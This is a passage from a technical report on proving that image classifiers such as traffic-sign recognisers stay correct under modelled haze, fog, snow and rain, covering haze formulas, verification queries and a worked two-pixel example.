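# Certified robustness of image classifiers to haze and other parametric weather perturbations

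## What a robustness certificate says about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as the kinds of road sign a country uses. Weather such as haze changes how a 30 km/h sign looks in a photograph, but the correct category stays the same. Certified robustness to haze is a mathematical proof that a particular classifier gives the right answer for a particular picture at every haze strength from zero up to a stated limit. Similar proofs exist for blur, contrast changes and small camera movements. Like haze, these are parametric perturbations, which are changes to an image that follow a formula with a few adjustable numbers.

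Research on such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are images that trained networks misclassify after changes too small for people to notice. Many training methods seemed to solve the problem until someone searched harder for errors. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) review this history in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A proof rules out every error within the changes it covers, so a better search cannot overturn it.

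### Scores and margins

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value at each pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. We scale each number to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The classifier $f$ turns this list of numbers, $x$, into one score per category and predicts the category with the highest score.

In most certification work $f$ is a neural network with rectified linear units (ReLUs). Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write it as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies to every resulting number the function

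$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits this step, and its outputs are the scores. Such a network consists of straight pieces. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, every score is a linear function of the pixels, and many proof methods rely on that.

The margin is the lead of the correct category $y$ over its strongest rival:

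$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x).$$

If a network gives a picture of a 30 km/h sign a score of 4.1 for "30" and at most 3.3 for any other class, the margin is 0.8. A positive margin means the network's answer is correct for that picture. But an ordinary network can have a large margin on a picture and lose all of it after a tiny change, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*.

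### Robustness over a set of pictures

Robustness is a statement about the margin on many pictures at once. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe the perturbation set $S(x)$ informally as the pictures that count as equivalent to $x$. For haze, it holds every blend of $x$ with the haze colour, from the clear picture up to the chosen limit. A classifier is robust at $x$ over $S(x)$ if

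$$m(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

Li and colleagues recast this as the problem of minimising the margin over the set. If the minimum is positive, the classifier is robust on the set, whereas a negative minimum means that the set contains a counterexample, an image that the classifier gets wrong. A certificate is a proof that no counterexample exists in the set.

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network reads one sign correctly at every haze strength up to 0.5. The engineer could run the network on copies of the image with haze at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but five correct answers would show only that the network is right at those five strengths. It could still fail at 0.37. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a study of haze on traffic signs, notes that success at one strength does not rule out failure in thinner haze. Testing at smaller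 intervals would still leave some strengths untested.

A deterministic proof gives a lower bound on the margin that holds for every haze strength between 0 and 0.5. If that bound is above zero, the classifier correctly labels every hazy image in the range, including those nobody has generated.

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. It classifies by majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies of a picture. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise on the pixels, the vote cannot change within a certain distance of the picture, and that this distance grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the method estimates them from a sample, and the estimate may be wrong. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary confidence as at least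 99.9%. This limits false guarantees, so given 10,000 pictures that all have counterexamples, the procedure would wrongly certify at most ten on average. The 99.9% is not the share of perturbed pictures classified correctly. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the original network used alone.

### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

Researchers use "verification" and "certification" loosely. Brau and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a classifier's answer is stable up to a perturbation size fixed in advance, and "certification" for finding a size within which it is stable. Mangal and colleagues find three meanings of "certified defence": a way of training, a measurement on test images, and a check during use. In this report, verification is the computation, a verifier is the program that performs it, and a certificate is the proof it produces.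 Results that hold only with high probability are called statistical guarantees.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim with either a certificate or a counterexample. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives. An incomplete verifier can also return "unknown". For example, if a picture's smallest margin over the set is 0.2, a verifier that uses loose approximations may only establish that the margin stays above −0.1, which leaves a true claim unproved. A violation inside the approximation does not count as a counterexample, because the real network may classify that picture correctly. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) call such cases spurious in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution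 Shifts*.

Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of the complete methods in the survey by Li and colleagues can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete methods run faster but give looser bounds.

Counterexamples are also easier for an outsider to check than certificates. Anyone can run the network on a claimed counterexample and look at the answer, whereas trusting a certificate usually means trusting the verifier's own code. That code may have bugs even if the algorithm it implements is sound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest whose organisers rerun every claimed counterexample on a fixed software version, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They still counted at least one answer that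 was wrong or lacked its counterexample for eight of the thirteen programs, with one for the winner, 94 for the program in fourth place and 955 for an unfinished newcomer. The organisers name machine-checkable proofs of robustness as a longer-term goal.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier finds a certificate. The true share of robust, correctly labeled images is at least the certified accuracy and at most the share that survives all known attacks, because the verifier may miss a proof that exists and the attacks may miss a counterexample.

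Ladner and colleagues list results that show how wide the remaining gap can be for a complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 57.19% of unaltered test images correctly. When every pixel value could shift by up to 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.49%, and the verifier ran out of time on a further 1.34% of images. The true figure therefore lies between 35.49% and 36.83%.

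At the smaller shift of 2/255, two other networks are harder to rank:

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Out of time | Possible range of true robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, but certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. The two networks' ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust.

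### Norm balls and why weather does not fit them

The shifts of 2/255 and 8/255 describe a norm ball, the set of all images that differ from $x$ by no more than a fixed amount $r$ in a chosen measure of distance:

$$B(x, r) = \{x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le r\}.$$

With $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, so each value can rise or fall by up to $r$ independently of the others. With $p = 2$, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, which combines the changes across the whole image. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a straight-line distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 steps each.

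Norm balls became the standard because the original worry was about changes too small to see, which a small ball captures, and because a ball has the exact definition that a proof needs. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone could formalise the general idea of two pictures meaning the same thing, and they defend norm-ball robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They also report the objections that a real-world attacker need not stay within the ball and that few attackers control every pixel.

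Even the traffic-sign problems in the 2026 competition follow this custom. All 45 use balls with $p = \infty$, with radii from 1 to 15 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The problems involve three networks trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of photographs in 43 classes.

Haze moves pixels much further than that, and it moves them together. For example, a grey-scale picture of a 30 km/h sign might have digits at brightness 0.2 on a face at 0.6, and nothing darker than the digits. White haze of strength 0.5 moves every pixel halfway to 1. The digits rise to 0.6 and the face to 0.8, so the contrast halves but the number stays legible. Because the digits have moved by 0.4, the smallest ball with $p = \infty$ around the original picture that contains the hazy one has radius 0.4. That ball also allows any face pixel to drop to 0.2 and any digit pixel to rise to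 0.6. It therefore contains a haze-free picture of an 80 km/h sign in full contrast, which a classifier that answered "30" throughout the ball would misread.

No classifier can be correct throughout the balls of radius 0.5 around pictures of two different signs. A uniform mid-grey picture lies within 0.5 of every possible picture, so it belongs to both balls, but a classifier can give it only one label. White haze of strength 0.5 requires a ball at least this large if the picture contains even one black pixel, because the haze changes that pixel by 0.5.

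Similar problems arise with smaller perturbations of ordinary photographs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two altered versions of a photograph labelled "tennis ball". One is at a straight-line distance of 24.3 from the original and looks almost the same, while the other is slightly closer, at 23.2, but no longer contains the ball. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites earlier work in which shifts of 32/255 per pixel value were enough to blend one CIFAR-10 category into another.

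Good norm-ball results may not be a reliable sign that a network also copes well with haze. Paterson and colleagues tabulate a few traffic-sign images on which two small networks first failed at pixel shifts between 0.002 and 0.010, and at haze strengths between 0.225 and 0.830. On some of these images, the network that withstood the larger pixel shift withstood less haze.

The remedy is to measure the change by the formula's parameters. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) does this for rotation, lightness, contrast and similar changes, and treats the pixel ball as the special case in which every pixel has its own parameter. Uniform haze of a fixed colour has one parameter, the haze strength, so the perturbation set shrinks from a 3,072-dimensional block to a line segment that runs from the clear picture towards the solid haze colour. This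 segment can include very hazy pictures without including pictures of a different sign.

### One image, one network, one formula

A certificate holds for a single starting image. To estimate robustness for signs in general, researchers certify many test images and calculate the certified share. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, for this step. If the images are a random sample of the population of interest, the estimate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true share for 10,000 images and about 14 points for 100, at 95% confidence.

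The starting image also needs a known label for the certificate to show that the answer is correct. In use, a camera supplies pictures without labels, so a program can prove only that the answer stays the same. Brau and colleagues observe that a network can be confidently wrong and still provably stable. If picture A lies in the norm ball around picture B, then B lies in the ball of the same radius around A, so a check on an altered picture also covers the unaltered one. Haze lacks this symmetry. Adding haze to an already hazy photograph produces only hazier pictures, so a proof that starts from that photograph does not cover the clear view.

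A certificate also applies to only one network. Retraining changes the weights, and therefore the function that the proof covers. Verifiers commonly analyze a network in full numerical precision, but the device in the car may round differently, which can also affect whether the certificate holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits that difference to build networks whose deployed versions misbehave in ways that every sound verifier known to its authors fails to detect. Because these networks were built deliberately, they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs by accident, but they do show that the proof covers the mathematical model of the network and not the running system.

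The proof covers only the images that the formula generates. If the formula spreads haze evenly over the image, the certificate does not show whether the classifier's prediction would hold in real fog that is thicker over the distant parts of the scene.

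## How haze and other weather are written as formulas

The standard formula for haze comes from the study of how far people can see through the air. It also applies to fog, because haze and fog fade a photograph in the same two ways. They stop some of the light from an object from reaching the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the line of sight. Haze consists of dust, smoke and other dry particles, while fog consists of water droplets. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (Li, You and colleagues, 2016) gives radii of 0.01 to 1 micrometre for haze particles and 1 to 10 micrometres for fog droplets.

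### Koschmieder's law

A pixel that shows an object at distance $d$ has brightness $J$ in perfectly clear air. The scattering coefficient $\beta$ is the fraction of light that haze removes per metre, so a thin slice of air of thickness $ds$ removes a fraction $\beta\,ds$ of the light that enters it. These losses compound exponentially over the whole path, and the light that arrives from the object is $J e^{-\beta d}$. The fraction that arrives, $t = e^{-\beta d}$, is called the transmission.

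Each slice also scatters some daylight towards the camera. Let $A$ be the brightness of an endless depth of haze. A slice at distance $s$ from the camera contributes $A\beta\,ds$, of which the share $e^{-\beta s}$ survives the rest of the trip. The sum over all slices between the camera and the object is the airlight:

$$\int_0^d A\beta e^{-\beta s}\,ds = A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right).$$

The pixel records both kinds of light, so its brightness is

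$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

Computer vision researchers call this Koschmieder's law. In the original 1924 law, as given in the World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility*, the contrast of an object seen against the horizon falls by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. Subtracting the formulas for two points at equal distance gives the same factor, because the airlight cancels and the difference in brightness is multiplied by $t$. Fog simulators still start from this law, including the one in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026).

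### The uniform blend

If everything in the picture is equally far away, $t$ is a single number. Writing $\varepsilon = 1 - t$ for the haze strength, $x$ for the clear picture and $C$ for the haze colour turns Koschmieder's law into

$$x' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C.$$

Paterson and colleagues use this blend to model haze in images of traffic signs, alongside one-parameter formulas for contrast and blur. They describe the blend as a simplification and $\varepsilon$ as a proxy for haze density.

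A flat sign nearly meets the equal-distance condition. If a sign 60 cm wide faces a camera 40 m away, its edge is about 1 mm farther from the camera than its centre. Turning the sign by 45 degrees puts one edge about 42 cm behind the other, but in fog with a visibility of 200 m, the transmission still differs by less than 1% between the two edges.

The uniform blend puts too little haze on the background. When the haze strength is 0.45 at the sign, it is 0.78 at a tree 100 m from the camera and practically 1 at the sky, but the uniform blend uses 0.45 for all three. Cropping the photograph tightly around the sign reduces this error but does not remove it, because background still fills 21% of a square picture when a round sign touches all four sides.

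### Haze strength and visibility

Haze strength depends on how thick the haze is and on how far away the object is. Weather services express the thickness as a visibility $V$. WMO defines its standard measure, the meteorological optical range, as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. A black object at that distance also keeps 5% of its contrast against the horizon. Setting $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $\beta = -\ln(0.05)/V \approx 3/V$, and therefore

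$$\varepsilon = 1 - 0.05^{\,d/V}.$$

For a sign at 40 m and a visibility of 200 m, the exponent is 0.2, the transmission is 0.55 and the haze strength is about 0.45. At a visibility of 100 m the exponent doubles to 0.4, and the haze strength is about 0.70. Other combinations work out as follows:

| Visibility | Sign at 20 m | Sign at 40 m | Sign at 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
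| 500 m | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 200 m | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 100 m | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 50 m | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Haze strength depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so a strength of 0.45 can mean a sign at 40 m in moderate fog or at 20 m in fog twice as thick. As a car drives towards a sign through steady fog, the haze strength falls, but the sign also grows in the picture, and each new picture needs its own certificate.

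*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that fog is defined as visibility below 1 km. In what meteorologists call haze, a sign 40 m away therefore has a haze strength below about 0.12. At a strength of 0.5, visibility is only 4.3 times the distance to the sign, or 173 m for a sign at 40 m, so "haze" proofs that reach such strengths are about fog.

Some work replaces the 5% contrast threshold with the 2% that Koschmieder proposed. *UniSER* (2025), a system for removing haze and similar effects from photographs, uses the matching formula $\beta \approx 3.912/V$ for its synthetic training haze. With this formula, a visibility of 200 m gives a sign at 40 m a haze strength of 0.54 instead of 0.45. WMO mentions proposed thresholds from 0.77% to 20%. It attributes the choice of 5% to the needs of pilots, who look for runway markings that stand out less from their surroundings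 than a dark object does against the sky. Automatic sensors measure how strongly the air weakens or scatters light and calculate the 5% range from that. Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the result as usually close to, but not the same as, visibility judged by contrast.

Published coefficients are worth checking against their formulas before reuse. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) gives a coefficient of 0.0375 per metre for a visibility of 100 m, but its own formula gives 0.030. At a distance of 40 m, using the printed value would raise the haze strength from 0.70 to 0.78.

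### What the blend leaves out

*DehazeNeRF* (2023), which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from hazy photographs, derives Koschmieder's law from the general equation for light in a scattering medium. The derivation holds only if the haze emits no light and absorbs almost none, light scatters only once, and the haze density and surrounding light are the same everywhere. Real fog violates some of these assumptions more than others.

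If fog density varies slowly from place to place, a single haze strength $\varepsilon$ still describes a picture of a sign, because lines of sight to different parts of the sign pass through nearly the same air. If a wisp of fog covers half the sign, no single value fits. Uneven density has more effect on how well $\varepsilon$ matches a weather report, because the fog on the road may be thicker than the fog at the weather station. Fog also thins with height, which *UniSER* models as an exponential decline.

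The assumption of single scattering is harder to defend in thick fog. Droplets deflect much of the light by small angles, and some of it still reaches the observer from a slightly wrong direction. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, find that this blurs fine details, while large objects keep more contrast than Koschmieder's law predicts. They conclude that the law describes how far away someone can identify fine details, but not how far away they can detect a large object in fog or a dust storm.

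Lee and Shang's example of a large object is a 6 m boat at 100 m, which spans an angle 200 times the resolution of the human eye. A 60 cm sign at 40 m spans about 50 times that resolution. If their argument carries over to cameras, the sign's digits should fade roughly as the formula predicts, and its outline should stay visible longer. The blend doesn't reproduce the blur or the extra contrast. Lee and Shang also cite a more favourable estimate by Horvath, who found the law accurate to within about 10% for a reasonably black target when the coefficient is averaged along the path.

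Haze colour is a further unknown. According to the dehazing survey by Li and colleagues, haze can look brownish or yellowish depending on the particles and the angle of view to the sun, whereas fog mostly takes its colour from the surrounding light. A constant colour also fails when strong sunlight falls on one part of the scene, as Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, point out. A certificate for white haze does not cover grey haze. However, a range of greys from $C_1$ to $C_2$ costs only one more parameter. With $w = \varepsilon C$, the formula becomes

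$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + w, \qquad \varepsilon C_1 \le w \le \varepsilon C_2.$$

The formula is linear in $\varepsilon$ and $w$. The perturbation set is now a triangle with the clear image at one corner, rather than a line segment.

The starting picture is never perfectly clear either. The same survey observes that even clear-day photographs contain some haze, especially over distant objects. If the picture already has haze of strength $a$ and the formula adds $\varepsilon$ of the same colour, the total is

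$$1 - (1-a)(1-\varepsilon).$$

On a day with a visibility of 5 km, $a$ is 0.024 for a sign at 40 m. A certificate for added haze from 0 to 0.50 covers total strengths from 0.024 to 0.512, a negligible shift. For a building 1 km away on the same day, $a$ is already 0.45. The formula also handles shadows incorrectly, because it keeps those in a photograph taken in sunshine, while real fog softens the light that falls on the sign.

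The blend also produces pictures with less noise than real photographs taken in haze. Suppose a camera adds random errors of about 0.02 to every pixel value, and the digits on a sign are 0.4 darker than its face, or 20 times the noise. Blending at a haze strength of 0.70 shrinks the difference to 0.12 and the noise in the original photograph to 0.006, so the ratio stays at 20. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the fog has reduced the difference, so the ratio is only about 6. A verifier could allow for this by placing a small norm ball around every hazy picture, but that would add a parameter for every pixel value.

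### Blending light or blending stored values

Koschmieder's law adds amounts of light. To apply it to photographs, Li and colleagues assume that pixel values are proportional to the light entering the camera. Ordinary image files do not meet this condition. They store values on a curved scale, which leaves more of the 256 brightness steps for dark tones. A common approximation raises the linear amount of light to the power $1/2.2$, where the 2.2 is known as gamma. Adding haze to a stored value $v$ then means decoding it, blending, and encoding the result:

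$$v' = \left((1-\varepsilon)\,v^{2.2} + \varepsilon\,C^{2.2}\right)^{1/2.2}.$$

The sign from the previous section, with digits at 0.2 on a face at 0.6, shows how much this matters. If those are stored values, white haze at 40 m and a visibility of 200 m ($\varepsilon = 0.45$) gives:

| Picture | Digits | Face | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Blend of stored values | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
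| Blend of linear light | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

The simple blend leaves more than twice as much contrast as the physical one. Paterson and colleagues apply their formula directly to each picture's red, green and blue values. If those values are gamma-encoded, a certificate up to $\varepsilon = 0.45$ would not guarantee robustness for a sign at 40 m in 200 m visibility.

A larger haze limit does not fully fix the mismatch, because no single strength in the simple blend matches the physical brightness of both the digits and the face. Matching the digits takes a strength of 0.63, and matching the face takes 0.52. The simple blend follows a straight line from the clear picture to the haze colour, while the physical blend follows a curve between the same end points because dark pixels brighten faster at first and bright ones catch up later.

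The nearest picture on the straight line, at a strength of about 0.60, differs from the physically blended one by 0.029 at both the digits and the face. This is about 7 of the 255 brightness steps, close to the 8/255 shift at which norm-ball certification becomes difficult. A certificate over the straight line therefore does not include the physically blended picture at any haze limit. But the curve still has only one parameter, and a verifier can cover all of it by enclosing short pieces.

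### Haze that thickens with distance

Simulating haze over a whole street scene requires a distance for every pixel. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* lists the required inputs as a clear colour picture, the haze colour and a transmission value at each pixel. Gao and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the distances from a single photograph.

Once the distances are fixed, one parameter is again enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the haze strength at a reference distance $d_0$, such as the distance to the sign. A pixel $i$ at distance $d_i$ then has the transmission

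$$t_i = (1-\varepsilon)^{\,d_i/d_0}.$$

If a sign at 40 m has $\varepsilon = 0.45$, its transmission is 0.55, and a tree at 100 m has a transmission of $0.55^{2.5}$, or about 0.22. Distant pixels approach the haze colour sooner than near ones, so the path through the space of pictures is curved even when each pixel's value is linear in its own transmission. Errors in the depth estimates also affect the certificate, because they change which pictures the formula generates.

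*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* assumes that distance rises evenly from zero at the bottom edge of the image to 160 m at the top, which avoids the need for depth estimates. This roughly suits an empty road but not an upright sign. A sign that fills a tenth of the image's height would be assigned depths spanning 16 m, so the simulated haze would fade its top more than its bottom.

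The number of parameters grows quickly once density or colour can vary across the scene. Gao and colleagues let both change smoothly from pixel to pixel when they search for haze that fools a classifier. Their simpler version uses one density and one brightness for the whole picture, and it is the only one of the two suited to a proof over a few parameters.

### The random fog of ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from the large ImageNet collection. Its fog is the best-known synthetic fog in classifier testing, but it does not follow Koschmieder's law. The diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing random landscapes, generates a separate fog cloud for each photograph.

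The software library YAMLE contains an adapted copy of the code that also handles smaller pictures. The algorithm starts with a coarse grid. It sets the centre of each square to a value based on the average of the corners plus a random number, and treats the points between the corners in the same way. Then it halves the spacing, shrinks the random numbers and repeats until every pixel has a value. The result is a cloudy grey pattern $P$, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $m$ is the brightest value in the photograph and $c$ is a constant for the severity level, the foggy picture is

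$$x' = (x + c\,P)\,\frac{m}{m + c}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon = c/(m+c)$ turns this into

$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,(mP),$$

which is the uniform blend with a cloud pattern in place of the haze colour. In Koschmieder's law the haze colour stays constant and the transmission falls with distance. In ImageNet-C the transmission is the same everywhere, and the "colour" varies at random between black and the brightest tone in the photograph. Near objects can therefore receive more fog than far ones, and where the pattern is dark the fog makes the scene darker.

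For photographs with $m = 1$, the five levels correspond to blend strengths of 0.60, 0.67, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.75. The third and fourth levels differ only in the roughness of the pattern. For pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the copy in YAMLE uses milder constants, which give blend strengths of 0.17, 0.33, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.60. These strengths cannot be converted to visibilities because the formula contains no distance.

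If the fog pattern is fixed, ImageNet-C fog is as easy to verify as uniform haze, because the pictures again lie on a line segment. Covering every possible pattern is far harder, because even at 32 by 32 pixels the algorithm draws 1,023 random numbers, one for every pixel except the first. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average accuracy on sampled fog rather than the worst case over a range, and they did not design the suite for proofs.

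### Snow, frost and rain

Snow in the same suite starts from a random number at each pixel. The code enlarges this random picture, deletes everything below a threshold to leave scattered flakes, and smears the flakes along a steep random direction. It also whitens the photograph itself. With $S$ for the layer of flakes, $S'$ for a copy of it turned upside down, and $g$ for a grey version of the photograph, the formula is

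$$x' = \min\bigl(1,\; a\,x + (1-a)\max(x,\,1.5\,g + 0.5) + S + S'\bigr).$$

For large photographs, $a$ falls from 0.8 at the mildest level to 0.55 at the most severe, which strengthens the whitening. The frost formula is simpler. The code adds a random crop $F$ from a photograph of ice crystals to get $a\,x + b\,F$, again capped at 1, so $a$ and $b$ can serve directly as parameters.

The suite has no category for rain streaks, although an additional corruption imitates water spattered on a lens. A simple rain formula adds a layer of bright streaks $R$ to a hazy picture:

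$$x' = \min\bigl(1,\; (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C + s\,R\bigr).$$

With the positions of the streaks fixed, this formula has two parameters, the haze strength $\varepsilon$ and the streak brightness $s$. Capping pixel values at 1 puts a kink in the path wherever a pixel reaches full brightness. Because $\min(1, z)$ equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$, the cap can be added as an extra layer in front of the classifier, and a verifier for ReLU networks can handle it exactly. The same approach works for the strength of a fixed layer of snowflakes.

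Proving robustness to rain or snow in general would require a formula that lets the streaks or flakes move. Each streak needs parameters for its position, length and slant, and a shower contains hundreds of streaks. Moving a streak also brightens some pixels while others return to normal, a change that no straight path through pixel values describes. A proof with two parameters therefore covers one fixed pattern of rain at many strengths. The conversion to visibility is also less reliable, because WMO considers the relation between transmission and optical range valid for fog droplets but advises more care with rain and snow.

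## How a guarantee over a range of haze is computed

To prove that a classifier labels an image correctly at every haze strength from 0 to $p$, a verifier searches that range for a strength at which some wrong category scores at least as high as the correct one. If it can prove that no such strength exists, the classifier is certified for that image over the whole range.

### The query

For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ and a haze colour $C$, the verifier receives these conditions:

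$$0 \le \varepsilon \le p, \qquad x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C, \qquad f_k(x') \ge f_y(x') \ \text{ for some } k \ne y.$$

Paterson and colleagues state their haze query in this form. Any solution is a counterexample, and a tie between two categories counts as an error. If the conditions contradict each other, there is no solution, so the margin is positive throughout the range.

The blend multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $x$, and products of two unknowns are difficult for verifiers that rely on linear arithmetic. Here, however, the original pixel values are constants. Writing the blend for pixel value $i$ as

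$$x'_i = x_i + \varepsilon\,(C_i - x_i)$$

shows that it follows a straight line as $\varepsilon$ grows. In white haze a black pixel brightens at the full rate of 1, and a white pixel does not change at all. If the clear picture could also vary, for example within a small norm ball, the query would contain a true product of unknowns and would no longer be linear.

The network's first layer multiplies the pixels by a matrix $W$ and adds constants $b$. Inserting the blend gives

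$$W x' + b = (W x + b) + \varepsilon\, W(C - x).$$

Both $Wx + b$ and $W(C-x)$ are fixed lists of numbers that a program can compute once. With 3,072 pixel values and 1,000 units in the first layer, $W$ has about three million entries, but the rewritten layer needs only one slope and one constant per unit. The later layers don't change, so the result is an ordinary network with a single input, $\varepsilon$. Semantify-NN, a tool for contrast and similar changes, also adds the perturbation as extra layers in front of the network.

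The gamma-encoded blend from the previous section follows a curve, so it needs an extra step. A verifier can cut the range of haze into short pieces, replace each pixel's curve on a piece with a straight line between its endpoints, and allow the pixel to deviate from that line by a small amount. For example, as white haze increases from 0 to 0.05, a pixel stored at 0.2 rises to about 0.31, and its curve deviates from the line by up to 0.007, or almost two of the 255 brightness steps. On a piece of length 0.01, the error falls below 0.001. These allowances give every pixel its own parameter again, so short pieces are most useful where dark pixels change fastest, which is in thin haze.

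### A classifier with two pixels

A toy example makes it possible to compare the methods by hand. The picture has two grey pixels, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, and the haze is white, so $C = 1$. The classifier's margin is

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5).$$

The first term rewards a right-hand pixel that is brighter than the left-hand one. The second subtracts a penalty if the left-hand pixel is brighter than 0.5. Haze turns the pixels into $0.2 + 0.8\varepsilon$ and $0.8 + 0.2\varepsilon$, so

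$$m(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 0.6 - 0.6\,\varepsilon & \text{for } \varepsilon \le 0.375,\\ 0.9 - 1.4\,\varepsilon & \text{for } \varepsilon \ge 0.375. \end{cases}$$

The margin reaches zero at the robustness threshold, $\varepsilon = 9/14$ (about 0.643). The query $p = 0.6$ is below this threshold, so the correct answer is a certificate. The smallest margin in the range is 0.06.

A norm ball cannot provide that certificate. Haze of strength 0.6 moves the left pixel by 0.48, so the ball needs at least that radius. A ball that large also contains the picture (0.68, 0.32), where the margin is −0.18, so even a perfect verifier would have to reject it. Uniform haze cannot produce this picture, because the left pixel is now the brighter one, and haze only multiplies the difference between two pixels by $1 - \varepsilon$, which never changes which one is brighter.

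### Splitting into cases

Each ReLU has two modes, off (zero output) and on. Once a verifier fixes the mode of every ReLU, all the conditions in the query are linear, and standard methods can decide whether they have a solution.

In the toy example with $p = 0.6$, the first ReLU always has a positive input, so only the second one needs a case split:

- If the second ReLU is off, then $\varepsilon \le 0.375$ and the margin is $0.6 - 0.6\varepsilon$. An error would require $\varepsilon \ge 1$, which contradicts the range.
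- If it is on, the margin is $0.9 - 1.4\varepsilon$. An error would require $1.4\varepsilon \ge 0.9$, but $\varepsilon \le 0.6$ implies $1.4\varepsilon \le 0.84$.

Neither case has a solution, so the certificate holds. With $p = 0.7$, the second case has solutions, such as $\varepsilon = 0.65$, where the margin is −0.01.

A network with $n$ undecided ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of modes, so a practical verifier has to rule out many of them without examining each one. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Marabou, the verifier that Paterson and colleagues used, does this. Marabou first computes limits on every value in the network, which settles the modes of many ReLUs. For the rest, it relaxes the ReLU conditions and searches for an assignment that violates them as little as possible in total. If the total violation is zero, the assignment is a counterexample.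 Otherwise, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest effect on the total, recomputes the limits in each branch, and continues the search.

The method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but it can be slow. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, could take several hours on a single example for a network with five inputs and 300 units. Marabou has since improved considerably and came second in the 2023 verification competition.

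A haze query also has far fewer possible combinations than $2^n$. The input to each first-layer ReLU changes linearly with $\varepsilon$, so each ReLU can switch at most once, and 1,000 of them produce at most 1,001 combinations along the range. Marabou can exploit the single input by splitting its range. When it divides a query among several processors, it does this by default if there are ten or fewer inputs, and splits on ReLUs otherwise.

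Marabou can also record a proof that another program can check. The proof is a tree of cases, with a list of multipliers for deriving a contradiction in each final case. In the second case above, multiplying $\varepsilon \le 0.6$ by 1.4 and comparing the result with $1.4\varepsilon \ge 0.9$ gives the contradiction $0.9 \le 0.84$. A checker only has to repeat these calculations and confirm that the tree covers every case. In the 2024 version, proof recording worked with only some of Marabou's features and not with its parallel mode.

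### Bounding the margin

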